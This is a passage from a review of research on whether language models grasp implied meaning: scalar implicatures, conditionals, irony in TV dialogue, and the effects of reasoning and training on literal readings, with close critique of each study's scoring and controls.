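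| Qwen 3 4B | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.90 / 0.71 | 0.59 / 0.91 | 0.78 / 0.58 |

Among the largest and newest models of each family, the best ones matched people's scores on "some" and on news. They scored lower on invented dialogue (0.81 against 0.91 for people) and natural dialogue (0.60 against 0.78). The researchers concluded that models don't understand unspoken beliefs the way people do.

The control casts doubt on whether these scores measure inference from the conversation. Models can answer items containing "some" without seeing the remark, because the interpretation spells out the enriched reading. One interpretation says that some places, but not all, "nail them for tax". Most things that are true of some places are not true of all, so a model can sensibly guess "true" from general knowledge. On invented dialogue, Llama 3.3 70B did better without the conversation than with it, so its 0.77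 is poor evidence that it inferred anything from what the speakers said. GPT-5.4's score rose from 0.44 to 0.81 when it could see the same conversations. On natural dialogue, GPT-5.4 scored lower than Llama, but seeing the conversation raised its score by 24 points and slightly lowered Llama's.

The test included only interpretations that the researchers expected people to accept, so a model that always answered "true" would get a perfect score. The smallest Qwen 3 model, without thinking, favoured "false" every time and scored zero. Without false interpretations, the test cannot separate a preference for one answer from an ability to draw the inference, and a small model can score very well. Qwen 3 4B matched people on natural dialogue and Gemma 3 4B came close, but Gemma accepted even more of the interpretations when it was not shown the conversation.

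The human scores come from a different measure, the seven-point ratings of likelihood. The researchers counted an item as recognised if its ratings were above the raters' own averages. Someone who gave most statements a 6 and this one a 5 would make the item less likely to count as recognised, even though 5 is on the "likely" side of the scale. The gap of 0.18 on natural dialogue therefore doesn't measure how much more often people accept the inference. The researchers also didn't ask people to judge the interpretations without the conversation.

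### Taking an inference back

The dataset's main novelty is a second remark that cancels what the first implied. For example, Aya might add that Cai must have found someone by now. A model passed an item if the second remark lowered the probability it gave to the implied belief by any amount. On natural dialogue, people passed 92 per cent of items, Qwen 3 14B with thinking passed 88 per cent, and GPT-5.4 with thinking passed only 36 per cent.

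The method probably explains much of the difference between GPT-5.4 and the small open model, which would otherwise be surprising. The researchers could read exact probabilities from the open models, so a fall from 0.97 to 0.96 counted. For GPT-5.4, they had to ask ten times and count the answers. If it had already said "false" all ten times, the count of "true" answers could not fall, and GPT-5.4 had rejected more than half of these implicatures to begin with.

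A fairer measure is how often a model takes back an inference that it did draw. The researchers' third score, which requires a model to pass both tests on the same item, lets us calculate this.

| Natural dialogue (50 items) | Accepted the implicature | Of those, lowered it after the cancellation |
|---|---|---|
| People | 39 | 36 (92%) |
| Qwen 3 32B, with thinking | 21 | 20 (95%) |
| GPT-5.4, with thinking | 22 | 17 (77%) |
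| Llama 3.3 70B | 30 | 18 (60%) |

By this calculation, Qwen had trouble accepting the implicatures in the first place, whereas Llama often failed to revise them. On invented dialogue, GPT-5.4 lowered its estimate for about 95 per cent of the implicatures it had accepted.

The researchers also tried follow-up remarks that supported the implicature or were unrelated to it, and concluded that models are better at keeping beliefs than at changing them. The scoring favours that result, because a model could keep a belief just by staying on the same side of 50 per cent, but had to raise the probability to strengthen one. A model that had already answered "true" ten times out of ten could not do that. The results were more telling when the speaker explicitly took the implication back, for example by saying "I'm not saying that you could help". Most models improved, but few were perfect outside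 the items with "some".

### Mown lawns and pizza in the oven

"If" allows a cleaner comparison, because the same grammatical form invites opposite inferences in different sentences. *Presupposition and Reasoning in Conditionals* (2026) points out that earlier datasets mostly used simple conditionals and left out such pragmatic factors. *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues, 2026) compared 313 people with 25 models, tested in October and November 2025, in Catalan, English, Italian and Spanish.

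In one item, nobody has mown the lawn. Mary had said that if Paul mowed it, he would get €50. The question is whether Paul got €50, based on what Mary says. In another, John is not hungry, and Mary says, "If John is hungry, there is pizza in the oven." The question is whether there is pizza in the oven.

In logic, "if p, then q" is true whenever p is false, whatever the facts about q, so Mary's remarks leave both questions open. A hearer who takes "if" to mean "if and only if" will answer no to both. But whether there is pizza in the oven doesn't depend on John's hunger. Mary mentions his hunger because the pizza would interest him if he were hungry, so a hearer can take her to mean that the pizza is there regardless. Morosi and colleagues counted "no" as correct for the lawn and "yes" for the pizza.

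| | Lawn type: "no" | Pizza type: "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| People | 88% | 57% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11% | 3% |
| Falcon 7B | 6% | 47% |

Most models fell into two groups. Twelve, including GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, followed the logical truth table. Eight, including Llama 3.3 70B, Kimi K2, Grok 4 Fast and GPT-4o-mini, treated every conditional as "if and only if". Falcon tended to say "yes" to everything, which is why it came closest to people on the pizza type. Reasoning models did no better than others, and the language of the questions made little difference, though some models answered Catalan questions in English or Spanish.

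Morosi and colleagues attribute the results to a "decontextualization bias". On their account, models learn from text without the situations in which people use it, so they default to literal meaning when it competes with an enriched reading. This explanation fits the first group better than the second. Llama enriched the lawn sentences more often than people did, but it wrongly enriched the pizza sentences in the same way, as though the pizza depended on John's appetite.

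The logical group may not have made a mistake. Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost always wrong on both types. To be wrong that often by answering only "yes" or "no", it would have had to say that Paul got the money and that there was no pizza. It is much more likely to have said that it couldn't tell from Mary's words. That answer is logically correct, and a model could easily give it when asked what is true "based on what Mary says". The researchers had a category for undetermined answers when they coded people's replies, but they sorted the models' replies only into true and false.

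People saw the same question and mostly enriched the lawn sentences, so the question's wording does not force a logical answer, though it may affect models more. In *Larry Caused the Car to Stop, But the Model Didn't Notice* (2026), Gemini Flash-Lite judged 188 pairs involving roundabout wordings like "caused the car to stop". It never gave the enriched answer when asked directly whether one sentence followed from another. It did so 41 times with step-by-step reasoning, and all 188 times when the prompt described the pragmatic principle. That last prompt may have nearly given away the answer, but the model could clearly apply the principle. Thinking can also have the opposite effect, as *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) links it to more literal readings of "some" and "or".

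The scoring of the pizza sentences is harder to defend. Only 57 per cent of people's answers were "correct", so a model that always answered "yes" would score far better than one that answered as people do. The low figure is not peculiar to this experiment, since Evcen and Barner found 58 per cent in an earlier study. If models are instead scored by their distance from people, Llama is 9 points away on the lawn type and 40 on the pizza type, while Gemini 2.5 Pro is 77 and 54 points away. Both models differ from people, but Llama's failure to distinguish the two types is the better evidence of a pragmatic weakness.

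### The right direction, but too strongly

Ratings can show how strongly a model draws an inference as well as whether it does. Brousse and Radpour's August 2026 study of "even" and "only" used sentences like "Even Mike can bake a cake", which suggests that Mike is not much of a cook, and "Only Mike can bake a cake", which suggests that he is a good one. On the scale from 1 to 5, people gave the "even" sentences an average of 2.07 for ability and Llama 3.3 70B gave them 1.41. The model gave every "only" sentence a 5, so its two averages were about 3.6 points apart, compared with about 2.2 for people. Both people and the model still rated "even" and "only" sentences differently when the scale was turned on its side or its labels were reversed.

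Mühlenbernd (2026), in *Social Meaning in Large Language Models*, found similar exaggeration in models' judgements of speakers. He compared these with the judgements of 371 people in an earlier experiment. In that experiment, an insurance agent asks what Jamie's stolen bicycle cost, and Jamie says either "$500" or "about $500". In another version, a friend who is vaguely thinking of buying a bicycle asks the same question. People thought precise speakers sounded more competent, knowledgeable, well prepared and helpful, but also more pedantic. Precision improved most of these impressions more with the insurance agent, who needs the exact figure, than with the friend.

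GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced the direction of all ten effects that had been reliable in people. To compare the sizes, Mühlenbernd divided the model's effect by the human one:

- effect size ratio = |difference in the model's ratings| ÷ |difference in people's ratings|
- deviation = the average of |ratio − 1| over the ten effects

If people rate the precise speaker half a point more competent than the approximate one, and a model rates her 1.5 points more competent, the ratio of the model's effect to people's is 3. That deviates from 1 by 2, so this effect enters the average as 2. The measure penalizes overstating an effect more than understating it, because a model that shows no effect has a deviation of only 1.

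| Prompt | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same instructions as people | 0.39 | 0.54 | 1.48 |
| With an example of reasoning about the wording | 0.35 | 0.72 | 2.09 |
| With a request to consider the speaker's knowledge and motives | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.85 |
| With both | 0.30 | 0.31 | 1.34 |

The added prompts correspond to two parts of Grice's argument: what else the speaker could have said, and what she knew and wanted. Mühlenbernd suggests that human inference may need both, since only the combined prompt improved every measure of calibration for all three models. The prompts can't establish that, because the one about knowledge and motives also included an instruction to give "a balanced social evaluation". This instruction would pull extreme ratings towards the middle whether or not the model took into account what Jamie knew. A prompt with only the instruction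 to be balanced would have been a useful control.

The exaggeration itself is better established, though its size depends on the model. A yes-or-no test would have missed it because all three models got every direction right.

### Invented stories and television comedy

Hu's stories are a few sentences long, and each is written to make a single point. Cao and colleagues tested whether success on such items carries over to longer dialogue. They took sixty scenes in English from *The Big Bang Theory* and sixty in Chinese from the comedy *My Own Swordsman*, covering humour, irony and flouted maxims. They shortened the scenes and changed the characters' names, but otherwise kept the dialogue. Ten native speakers of each language answered the same questions as the models, which ran with thinking switched off or kept to a minimum. The table shows averages across the three topics.

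| | English, short stories | English, television | Chinese, short stories | Chinese, television |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | – | 77% | – | 83% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 99% | 87% | 96% | 90% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86% | 71% | 85% | 82% |
| Qwen3-32B | 75% | 51% | 75% | 59% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68% | 41% | 54% | 23% |

All eight models did worse on television dialogue than on short stories, in both languages. Cao and colleagues suggest that longer dialogue requires a reader to combine information from several turns. But the television items may simply be harder, since people got nearly a quarter of the English ones wrong. The study has no human scores for the short stories, so it is unclear whether the drop is larger for models than for people.

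Gemini 3.5 Flash nevertheless beat the native speakers on all three topics in English, and on humour and irony in Chinese. Memorisation could explain some of this lead. The right answer to a humour item was the punchline from the broadcast script, and a model trained on the script might recognise it even with the names changed. In Chinese, most of Gemini's lead came from humour, where it scored 85 per cent and people scored 66.5 per cent. In English, it also led by 10 points on irony and 8 on maxims, where the researchers had written the answer options. Ten people are a small sample, but these results count against the general claim that models cannot follow implied meaning in extended dialogue.

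Natural conversation may still be difficult for language models despite these results. Scriptwriters write implications for an audience to notice, which the callers in the telephone recordings had no reason to do. Only Llama and Qwen models were tested in both studies, so the results do not show how well Gemini 3.5 Flash would do on those recordings.

The language of a model's developers also mattered. In English, the four models from Chinese developers averaged 67 per cent over all the tasks and the other four averaged 66 per cent, so an English-only test would have shown almost no difference between the groups. In Chinese, the averages were 71 and 56 per cent.

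When models misinterpreted remarks in the television scenes, they were more likely than people to have taken them literally. Literal answers made up 54 per cent of the models' errors on English irony, compared with 45 per cent of people's. For Chinese irony, the figures were 76 and 15 per cent, though people made only twenty errors. Asking models to consider what the speaker was thinking reduced the share of literal errors, but it did not always lead them to the right interpretation. On the short stories, models in many cases switched from the literal answer to another wrong one.

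## What extended reasoning and training do to a model's readings

Many reasoning models have a setting that controls how much they think before answering. Researchers can't control this directly in people, though they can hurry them or make them remember dots. In *Entertain, then Cancel*, Zhizhuo Kou and colleagues (2026) used the setting to test whether more thinking makes a model's reading of "some" more enriched or more literal, in 40 open models and seven closed ones. Each model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) stayed the same, so differences between models cannot explain the results.

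### The same model with and without thinking

In a typical item, a speaker says, "Some boys play." The model then sees the statement "Not all boys play" and has to say whether it would conclude that the speaker believes it. As in the inference task for people, "yes" counts as the enriched reading and "no" as the literal one. Each model answered once with thinking off and once with thinking that ran until the model stopped or reached 8,192 tokens. With some models, the researchers also cut the thinking short. Models whose thinking could not be turned off received an empty thinking passage instead, and for GPT-5 the comparison is between the lowest and highest effort settings.

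The main measure is the reading rate:

R = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_N) / N

Here N is the number of items, and rᵢ is the share of the model's answers to item i that fit the enriched reading, leaving out answers that commit to neither. The effect of thinking is R with thinking minus R without it. A second measure uses the probabilities of the two answers at the point where the model has to choose:

L = log [P(enriched answer | prompt, thinking) / P(literal answer | prompt, thinking)]

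These log-odds are zero when the two answers are equally probable and about 1.1 when the enriched one is three times as probable. They can show a shift in preference that is too small to change the answer.

The table gives the effect of thinking, in percentage points, for seven models. Pairs such as good/excellent have their own column, and the indirect answers are exchanges like the one about Juan having to work. An asterisk marks a change that was not statistically reliable.

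| Model | "Some" | "Or" | Good/excellent and similar | Indirect answers (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | −28.2 | −36.4 | +5.5 | +6.5* |
| Qwen3-32B | −51.3 | −46.5 | +4.0 | +2.5* |
| gpt-oss-20b | −30.8 | −24.7 | −0.3* | +3.2* |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | −50.0 | −57.6 | −32.9 | +26.0 |
| GPT-5 | −20.6 | −18.8 | +7.5 | +6.2* |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +21.2 | +10.6* | +20.8 | +2.5* |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +8.9 | +1.9* | +41.7 | +10.0 |

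With thinking turned on, 30 of the 40 open models read "some", "or" or both more literally. Four became less literal, five showed no reliable change, and one changed only when the options were "yes" and "no". The main sets had only 26 to 33 items per word, but Kou and colleagues also tested Qwen3-8B on 300 items per word, and thinking lowered its rate of non-literal readings by 37.7 points for both words. The newer GPT-5.4 became more literal on "or" but not on "some".

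Thinking tended to improve inferences that depend more on context. In Qwen3-8B, it raised accuracy by 22.2 points on presuppositions, 10.7 on figurative language and 17.5 on a second set of indirect answers. Thinking therefore doesn't make this model worse at implied meaning in general.

*Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models* independently compares models' responses with and without thinking on the 46 telephone remarks with "some". With up to 512 tokens of thinking, Qwen 3 8B recognised nine fewer of the implicatures than without thinking, and the 14B version recognised fourteen fewer. GPT-5.2 recognised six fewer and GPT-5.4 three fewer, but Qwen 3 4B recognised no fewer and the 32B version only one fewer. The study's true-or-false question may itself encourage a strict answer.

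### A change of reading or a change of answer

In the main task "no" is the literal answer, so a model that says "no" more often after thinking will look more literal, however it interprets "some". To check for this, Kou and colleagues reversed the question, asking whether the speaker's remark still left open the possibility that the second statement was true, which made "no" the enriched answer. Thinking then raised Qwen3-8B's rate of enriched readings by 22.7 points, from almost zero. Since thinking moved the model towards "no" on both questions, part of the drop in the main task comes from a preference for that answer.

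The evidence from some other models is better. Qwen3.5-9B became more literal on both versions of the question, and so did gpt-oss-20b on "some". With the speaker's remark removed, GPT-5 said "yes" more often at high effort. That preference for "yes" should have raised its reading rate on the original question, but the rate fell.

The researchers also ran a version without yes-or-no answers, in which 21 of 24 models became more literal on at least one of the two words. They told each model to assume that the first sentence was true and asked whether the second must be true, may be true or false, or must be false. A preference for "yes" or "no" can't affect these answers, but the format also turns the item into a logic exercise, where the literal answer is correct. A model could give that answer and still expect a speaker who says "some" to mean "not all".

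The effect of thinking on Claude Sonnet 4.6 depended on the question format. Thinking raised its rate of enriched readings of "some" and "or" in the yes-or-no task, but lowered it by 9.7 points in the three-way version and also lowered it when the question was reversed. Much of the original rise came from a greater tendency to answer "yes". With thinking, Claude Opus 4.8 gave slightly more enriched answers whichever way the question was asked, so this looks like a real change in its readings. The DeepSeek-V4 models were tested only on the original yes-or-no version, so their rise could reflect either a change in reading or a stronger preference for "yes".

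The items are also more varied than "Some boys play" suggests. In one, the speaker says, "All teenagers criticize Guy", and the question is whether she believes that "Some teenagers criticize Guy" is false. "Yes" counts as the enriched answer, because "all" contradicts "some but not all". Few people would probably say yes, so a model that switches to "no" after thinking may be answering more like people do. The average can also hide opposite effects. In Qwen3.8-27B, thinking lowered the reading rate by 59.7 points when both sentences were negative, but raised it by 56.2 points when only the first was negative, as in the inference from "Not all boys play" to "Some boys play".

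### Cutting the reasoning short

To find out when the answer changes, Kou and colleagues cut the thinking text a model had already produced after 32 tokens, 64 tokens and so on up to 2,048, and made the model answer at each cut. Qwen3-8B gave the enriched reading of "some" 35.8 per cent of the time with no thinking text, 52.0 per cent after 128 tokens and 1.1 per cent with the full text. The rate for "or" also rose and then fell, a pattern the researchers call "entertain, then cancel".

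New runs with a limit on thinking gave a similar result. On the smaller set of items, a limit of 128 tokens raised Qwen3-8B's rate of enriched readings of "some" by 37.2 points, while a limit of 1,024 lowered it by 21.8. Qwen3-32B and Phi-4-reasoning did not show the early rise. They began with mostly enriched answers, and their rates only fell.

In 67.4 per cent of Qwen3-8B's texts about "some", at least one early cut produced the enriched answer and the final answer was literal. This is weak evidence that the model moved from one reading to the other, because each text had up to eight cuts. A model that gave the enriched answer at random at one cut in ten would still give it at least once in 57 per cent of texts with eight cuts. The average curve is better evidence, although Qwen3-8B's growing preference for "no" may account for part of it.

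The method shows what a model answers when interrupted. It doesn't show that the model had the enriched reading before the interruption, or that it would have answered at that point without it. In one published example about elephants and mammals, the reasoning is cut just after "maybe the answer is No", yet the model answers "Yes", so the answer evidently doesn't just repeat the conclusion the text had reached. The answers and the log-odds can also disagree. After 32 tokens, Phi-4-reasoning gave many more enriched answers for pairs like good/excellent, but its log-odds hardly moved and still favoured the literal answer. Kou and colleagues accept that they intervened on the text and did not observe an internal state.

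The researchers had expected the answer to change after words such as "technically" or "strictly speaking". Such words came before the change in only 20.6 per cent of the Qwen3-8B texts where the answer changed, and they were just as common in texts where it did not.

### Where in training the literal reading appears

Developers first train a model to predict text and then adjust it in several stages. They may fine-tune it on worked examples of reasoning, train it to give the kinds of answers that raters prefer, and use reinforcement learning to reward correct answers to problems such as those in mathematics. For some open models, developers have published a copy from each stage. Kou and colleagues compared these copies without extended reasoning. They gave each copy four worked examples and then measured the probabilities it assigned to the two answers.

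| Model and stage | Enriched reading of "some" |
|---|---|
| OLMo-3, text prediction only | 75.6% |
| then fine-tuned on reasoning text | 39.7% |
| then preference training | 53.8% |
| then reinforcement learning | 32.1% |
| OLMo-3, reinforcement learning on mathematics straight after text prediction | 78.2% |
| Tülu-3, after fine-tuning | 46.2% |
| then preference training | 14.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, text prediction only | 41.0% |
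| fine-tuned on reasoning text from DeepSeek-R1 | 85.9% |

OLMo-3 had therefore learned to favour "not all" from ordinary text and lost much of that preference when it learned to reason in writing. Qwen2.5-7B's rate of "not all" readings more than doubled after similar fine-tuning, so training on reasoning text does not always weaken the preference. In Tülu-3 the drop came with preference training. The researchers had predicted that it would come with reinforcement learning, because checking answers might teach a model to check what a sentence strictly entails. In two of these families it came earlier, and reinforcement learning on mathematics alone did not produce it in OLMo-3. Because the stages also differ in their data and methods, the comparison cannot identify what caused the change at a given stage.

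### What the speaker has checked

The same study includes a test much closer to Grice's argument. Kou and colleagues wrote 50 scenarios in which a speaker has checked all or only part of a set of objects and then makes a statement containing "some". A panel of at least five people with doctoral-level training discussed 24 of the scenarios. The panel agreed that "some" was misleading in all 12 cases where the speaker had checked everything and acceptable in all 12 where she had not.

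Most models' readings depended little on whether the speaker was fully or partly informed. With thinking, Qwen3-32B's rate of enriched readings was only 4.2 points higher for a fully informed speaker than for a partly informed one. The gap may have been small because the model rarely gave enriched answers after thinking. The main exception was gpt-oss-120b, whose gap was 84.0 points at low effort and 62.5 points at high effort. More thinking made this model less sensitive to the speaker's knowledge, which on Grice's account should matter most, though it remained far more sensitive than the others.

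### Failed predictions and a modest remedy

The researchers registered their predictions before the main runs and report the failures in full. They expected that the effect of thinking might change direction as models became more capable, but it did not do so consistently. As a counterpart to the memory load in human experiments, they placed 2,048 words of irrelevant text before the question. This lowered Qwen3-8B's reading rate from 22.6 to 14.2 per cent but raised Qwen3-14B's from 14.5 to 20.9. They did not make a planned comparison with human rates for individual word pairs. The prediction they favoured held only in part, because Qwen3-14B showed no overall fall across "some", "or" and words such as "might".

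Sentences like "Some elephants are mammals" were little use for the comparison because Qwen3-8B gave the literal answer to 96.7 per cent of them without thinking, which left little room for thinking to increase that share.

Four registered attempts to restore the enriched reading also failed the researchers' own tests. A fifth, which they call exploratory, uses a model's answer after 128 tokens of thinking whenever the question is about what the speaker of a sentence with "some" or "or" believes. Enriched answers rose from 1.2 to 20.5 per cent in Qwen3-8B and from 2.2 to 8.1 per cent in a related DeepSeek model. The procedure is not used on literal questions, so accuracy on them did not fall. The average score over all tasks rose by 1.4 points, compared with 2.3 points with an instruction suited to the task.

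In a smaller experiment, the researchers began the thinking passage with a sentence about what the speaker intends to convey, then let the model continue. Qwen3.5-9B gave the enriched reading of "some" 44.9 per cent of the time, compared with 1.3 per cent with ordinary thinking and 39.7 per cent without thinking. When the opening sentence was about careful reasoning instead, the rate was 11.5 per cent. The effect was weaker in Qwen3-8B, but in both models the focus of the thinking mattered as well as its length.

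### Default, effort or neither

Kou and colleagues conclude that their results fit the default account better than the effort account. They say they are not committing to a cognitive mechanism, which is wise because both accounts are about human hearers and the study had no human participants. The conclusion is doubtful even as an analogy.

One version of the effort account predicts that more thinking will produce more enrichment, such as reading "some" as "some but not all". This assumes that writing out its reasoning helps a model in the way that time and working memory help a person. But relevance theory says that enrichment takes effort, which doesn't mean that more effort will produce enrichment. A model can use a thousand tokens on something else, such as checking what "some" entails. People given more time to judge a sentence enriched it more often, but nobody had asked them to write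 out an argument first. Noveck's box game may be a closer parallel, since adults became much more literal after practice questions that made the game look like a logic exercise.

The default account fits no better. On Levinson's account, a hearer cancels the inference "not all" only when something conflicts with it, and nothing does in "Some boys play". Kou and colleagues add another reason to cancel, a check of the literal meaning, and their explanation relies on it. But the literal meaning of "some" is always compatible with "all", so a hearer who cancelled for that reason would never keep the inference.

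Calling the enriched reading the default is also a problem. The researchers define a model's default as the reading it chooses without thinking, and Qwen3-8B chose the literal one nearly two thirds of the time. The effort account would predict the model's early rise to 52.0 per cent enriched readings from a little extra processing, and only the later fall goes against it. Qwen3-32B fits the default pattern better. The rise in DeepSeek-V4 is what the researchers' version of the effort account predicts, unless it is only a drift towards "yes". Because the models vary so much, training is a more plausible explanation for the results than any general fact about how implicatures work.

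### Thinking about other minds

If thinking made models worse at theory of mind, the ability to reason about what other people know and want, that might explain part of the literal shift. The evidence on whether thinking helps theory of mind is mixed.

*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five reasoning models with four others on three sets of questions. The reasoning models did better on one set, worse on another and had mixed results on the third, HiToM, which tests nested beliefs, such as where one character thinks another thinks an object is. On HiToM, OpenAI's o3 scored 83.8 per cent at its lowest effort setting and 69.3 per cent at its highest. Limiting the smaller Qwen3 model's thinking also improved its score. However, Gong and colleagues capped output at 2,048 tokens where a model allowed it, and DeepSeek-R1's errors were concentrated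 in responses of 8,000 to 10,000 characters, which is roughly that length, so some of them may have been unfinished answers.

*From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (Zhong, Lai and colleagues, 2026) reports another weakness in HiToM. A model can answer 99 per cent of the hardest questions correctly by always naming the place where the object was when the first person in the chain left. A falling score on HiToM is therefore poor evidence about reasoning over beliefs. ToMATO, the set on which Gong's reasoning models did worse, passed the same check, but the gaps there were at most six points and changing the effort setting made almost no difference.

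Zhong and colleagues then trained small models by reinforcement learning on four sets without such shortcuts. Models that wrote out their reasoning scored about 7 points higher on average than models trained the same way without it. The two studies are compatible because Zhong's models learned to reason from stories about people, whereas Gong tested general-purpose models. As with OLMo-3 and Qwen2.5, the effect of reasoning seems to depend on how the model was trained to use it.

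De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, switched thinking on and off in the same Claude model. On a test of nested beliefs, it answered every question correctly with thinking and 92 per cent without. On fourteen altered versions of familiar puzzles, it scored 71 per cent with thinking and 50 per cent without. In one puzzle, Jake puts toys in a box and labels it "nike shoes" himself. Without thinking, Claude said he would believe it held shoes, but it corrected itself when asked why. De Haan and colleagues reasonably conclude that thinking made the model more reliable at giving answers it was already able to find. Results on familiar puzzles warrant caution in any case, since *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that larger models did better when a character's belief was false but worse when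 it was true.

*Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) includes a game that comes closer to what a Gricean listener has to do. Two copies of a model, each with a different profession, must choose the same word from a list of four without communicating. If only the first player knows both professions, it should choose the word that suits the second player's, because the second player doesn't know the first's. Gemini 3.1 Pro managed this almost every time. Most other models did so in only 20 to 30 per cent of games, often because the first player didn't take into account what the second didn't know. Prompts that asked for reasoning tended to reduce accidental matches, but only the most capable models used the reasoning to coordinate successfully. The weaker ones confused what they knew with what their partner knew. The same confusion could explain why most models made so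 little use of what a speaker had checked, although the two studies gave these tasks to different models.

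## What agreement between models and people shows

A one-line program that printed "not all" whenever it received a sentence with "some" would agree with nearly everybody in van Tiel's inference task without reasoning about a speaker. Language models are far more complicated, but their agreement with people doesn't by itself show that they reason about speakers either.

*Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) distinguishes two things researchers may mean when they call a model human-like. A model matches people's behaviour if it draws the same conclusion as they do about a speaker's state of mind from the same observation, such as a remark. It matches their computation only if it reaches that conclusion by the same process.

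A program can multiply correctly by looking up each product in a table, but it fails when given a pair of numbers that isn't in the table. Hu and colleagues also imagine a robot that raises its arm to its forehead whenever a red dot is in view. It would pass the mirror test, in which a child or an animal shows self-recognition by touching a mark on its own face. The robot's success would not show that it recognised itself, nor that the test is useless for children. Similarly, if a model passes an experiment on "some" by using a shortcut, the experiment may still be a good test for people.

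### Items the model has seen

Models learn from text that includes published experiments, often with a discussion of how people answered. A model may therefore have learned both the test sentence "Some elephants are mammals" and people's answers to it. The best control is to write new items with the same structure, check that people find them equally hard, and see whether the model does worse on them than on the published ones.

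Researchers can also look for memorised wording. *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* (2024) describes giving a model the beginning of an item to see whether it produces the rest word for word. A model that does so was probably trained on the item, but failure doesn't rule this out, because models usually need repeated exposure to a text to memorise it exactly.

*Centaur* (2024) reports a subtler check on a large collection of psychology experiments. The method adds up the log probabilities a model gives to successive words of a text, and fits this curve to the total after x words:

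f(x) = −A(1 − e^(−Bx))

In a memorised text, the model soon predicts each next word with near certainty, so the total levels off early and B is large. The check found no sign of memorisation in any of the experiments. But it would not detect whether a model's training data described a finding in different words, which is just as serious a problem for well-known results about "some".

New items offer less protection when a company keeps updating its model. Hu and colleagues describe "training away", in which developers train a model on the questions it failed. The model then passes, though its general method may not have improved. The researchers recommend testing models that no longer change, preferably open ones.

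### Answers that need no speaker

A model can also find the right answer from associations between words. In one of Hu and colleagues' examples, Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen, and Sally moves it to the bedroom while Anne is away. A model could correctly predict that Anne will look in the kitchen just because forks are usually there. Swapping the two rooms would show whether a model was doing this.

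As a control for implicatures, researchers can remove the remark. *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models* did this and found that models often gave the expected answer anyway. A stricter control keeps the remark and changes what the speaker knows, as in the experiment with Laura's letters. A model that relied only on word associations would be unlikely to reproduce people's bets across different numbers of opened letters.

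Altered items can be unfair, though. In a well-known puzzle, a bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate", and Sam, who can't see inside, believes the label. When researchers made the bag transparent, several models still answered that Sam expected chocolate. But people also did worse on such altered versions, so a fair comparison requires testing people on the same items.

The description itself may also mislead. Hu and colleagues add the sentence "She cannot taste what is in the bag" to the puzzle. Someone watching the scene would ignore this fact, but a reader may assume that the writer mentioned it for a reason and conclude that Sam has to rely on the label. A model could therefore get the answer wrong by applying something like Grice's maxim of Relation.

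### Averages that agree when the answers don't

A model can match people's average acceptance rate while disagreeing with them about individual sentences. If people accept one sentence 90 per cent of the time and another 10 per cent, and a model does the reverse, both average 50 per cent. Comparing the results sentence by sentence reveals the mismatch. Comparing the spread of answers also shows whether a group is split, as the Leuven students were.

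Franke and colleagues measured how badly GPT-3.5's scores for single items failed to match people's choices in their reference game. They fitted two models to people's choices, simulated new choices from each, and calculated how often the simulated choices fitted the model as badly as the real ones. With an RSA model that treated all items alike, this happened in 29 per cent of simulations for speakers and 21 per cent for listeners, which is an acceptable fit. With a model built on GPT-3.5's scores for each item, it practically never happened. Each of the 100 items had only about six human answers in each role, so the check could have missed a smaller mismatch.

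### Judging a sentence and producing one

Most tests put a model in the hearer's position, but Grice's maxims are about what speakers do. *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (Sieker and Zarrieß, 2026) compared the two roles in 14 models. Each model had to produce appropriate language and judge it, using the same underlying items.

The task closest to scalar implicature used short German stories about fruit. It relied on the idea that speakers are supposed to choose the word that takes more for granted when the context supports it. For example, "A sun is shining" sounds wrong because everyone knows there is only one sun, so the speaker should have said "the". As in scalar implicature, hearers compare the word used with a stronger alternative. As speakers, the models filled a gap with one of two words, such as "the" or "a". As listeners, they judged whether a completed sentence was appropriate.

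Many models were better at judging (the listener's task) than at choosing a word (the speaker's task). Qwen-3-14B's accuracy was 56 percentage points higher as a listener than as a speaker, and Mistral-7B's was 36 points higher. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were better as speakers. Both always chose the right word, but GPT-5's judgements were right only 86 per cent of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5's only 82 per cent.

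Sieker and Zarrieß take the general pattern as evidence that judging and producing are partly separate abilities. The results from the children who gave Mr. Caveman a middle-sized strawberry suggest another possibility for GPT-5 and Claude. These models may reliably choose "the" but still accept "a" as good enough. Replacing the two answers with a graded scale would help to test this.

A second task used questions with false assumptions, such as "How old is the current king of France?" A good speaker points out that there is no king. In one set of German questions about politics, Mistral-7B rejected the false assumption only 2 per cent of the time, but correctly judged whether a reply had done so just over 30 per cent of the time. This is weak evidence that the model can judge replies, because guessing among the three possible labels would be right about a third of the time.

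The researchers also examined whether a model that judged an item correctly was more likely to produce the right answer to it. On the same questions, GPT-4o had rejected the false assumption in 97 per cent of the items it judged correctly and 3 per cent of those it judged wrongly. This difference may not show a close link between the two abilities. If GPT-4o was judging its own replies, it could have produced much the same figures by labelling nearly every reply a rejection, because that label would be correct only when the reply had rejected the assumption. In the fruit stories the relation was mostly reversed, with models choosing the right word less often on items they had judged correctly.

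In the third task, models completed or judged logical conclusions. GPT-4.1 scored 28 points higher at completing them than at judging them, and GPT-5 had perfect scores on both. Claude's judging score is uninformative because only 5 per cent of its answers were in a usable format.

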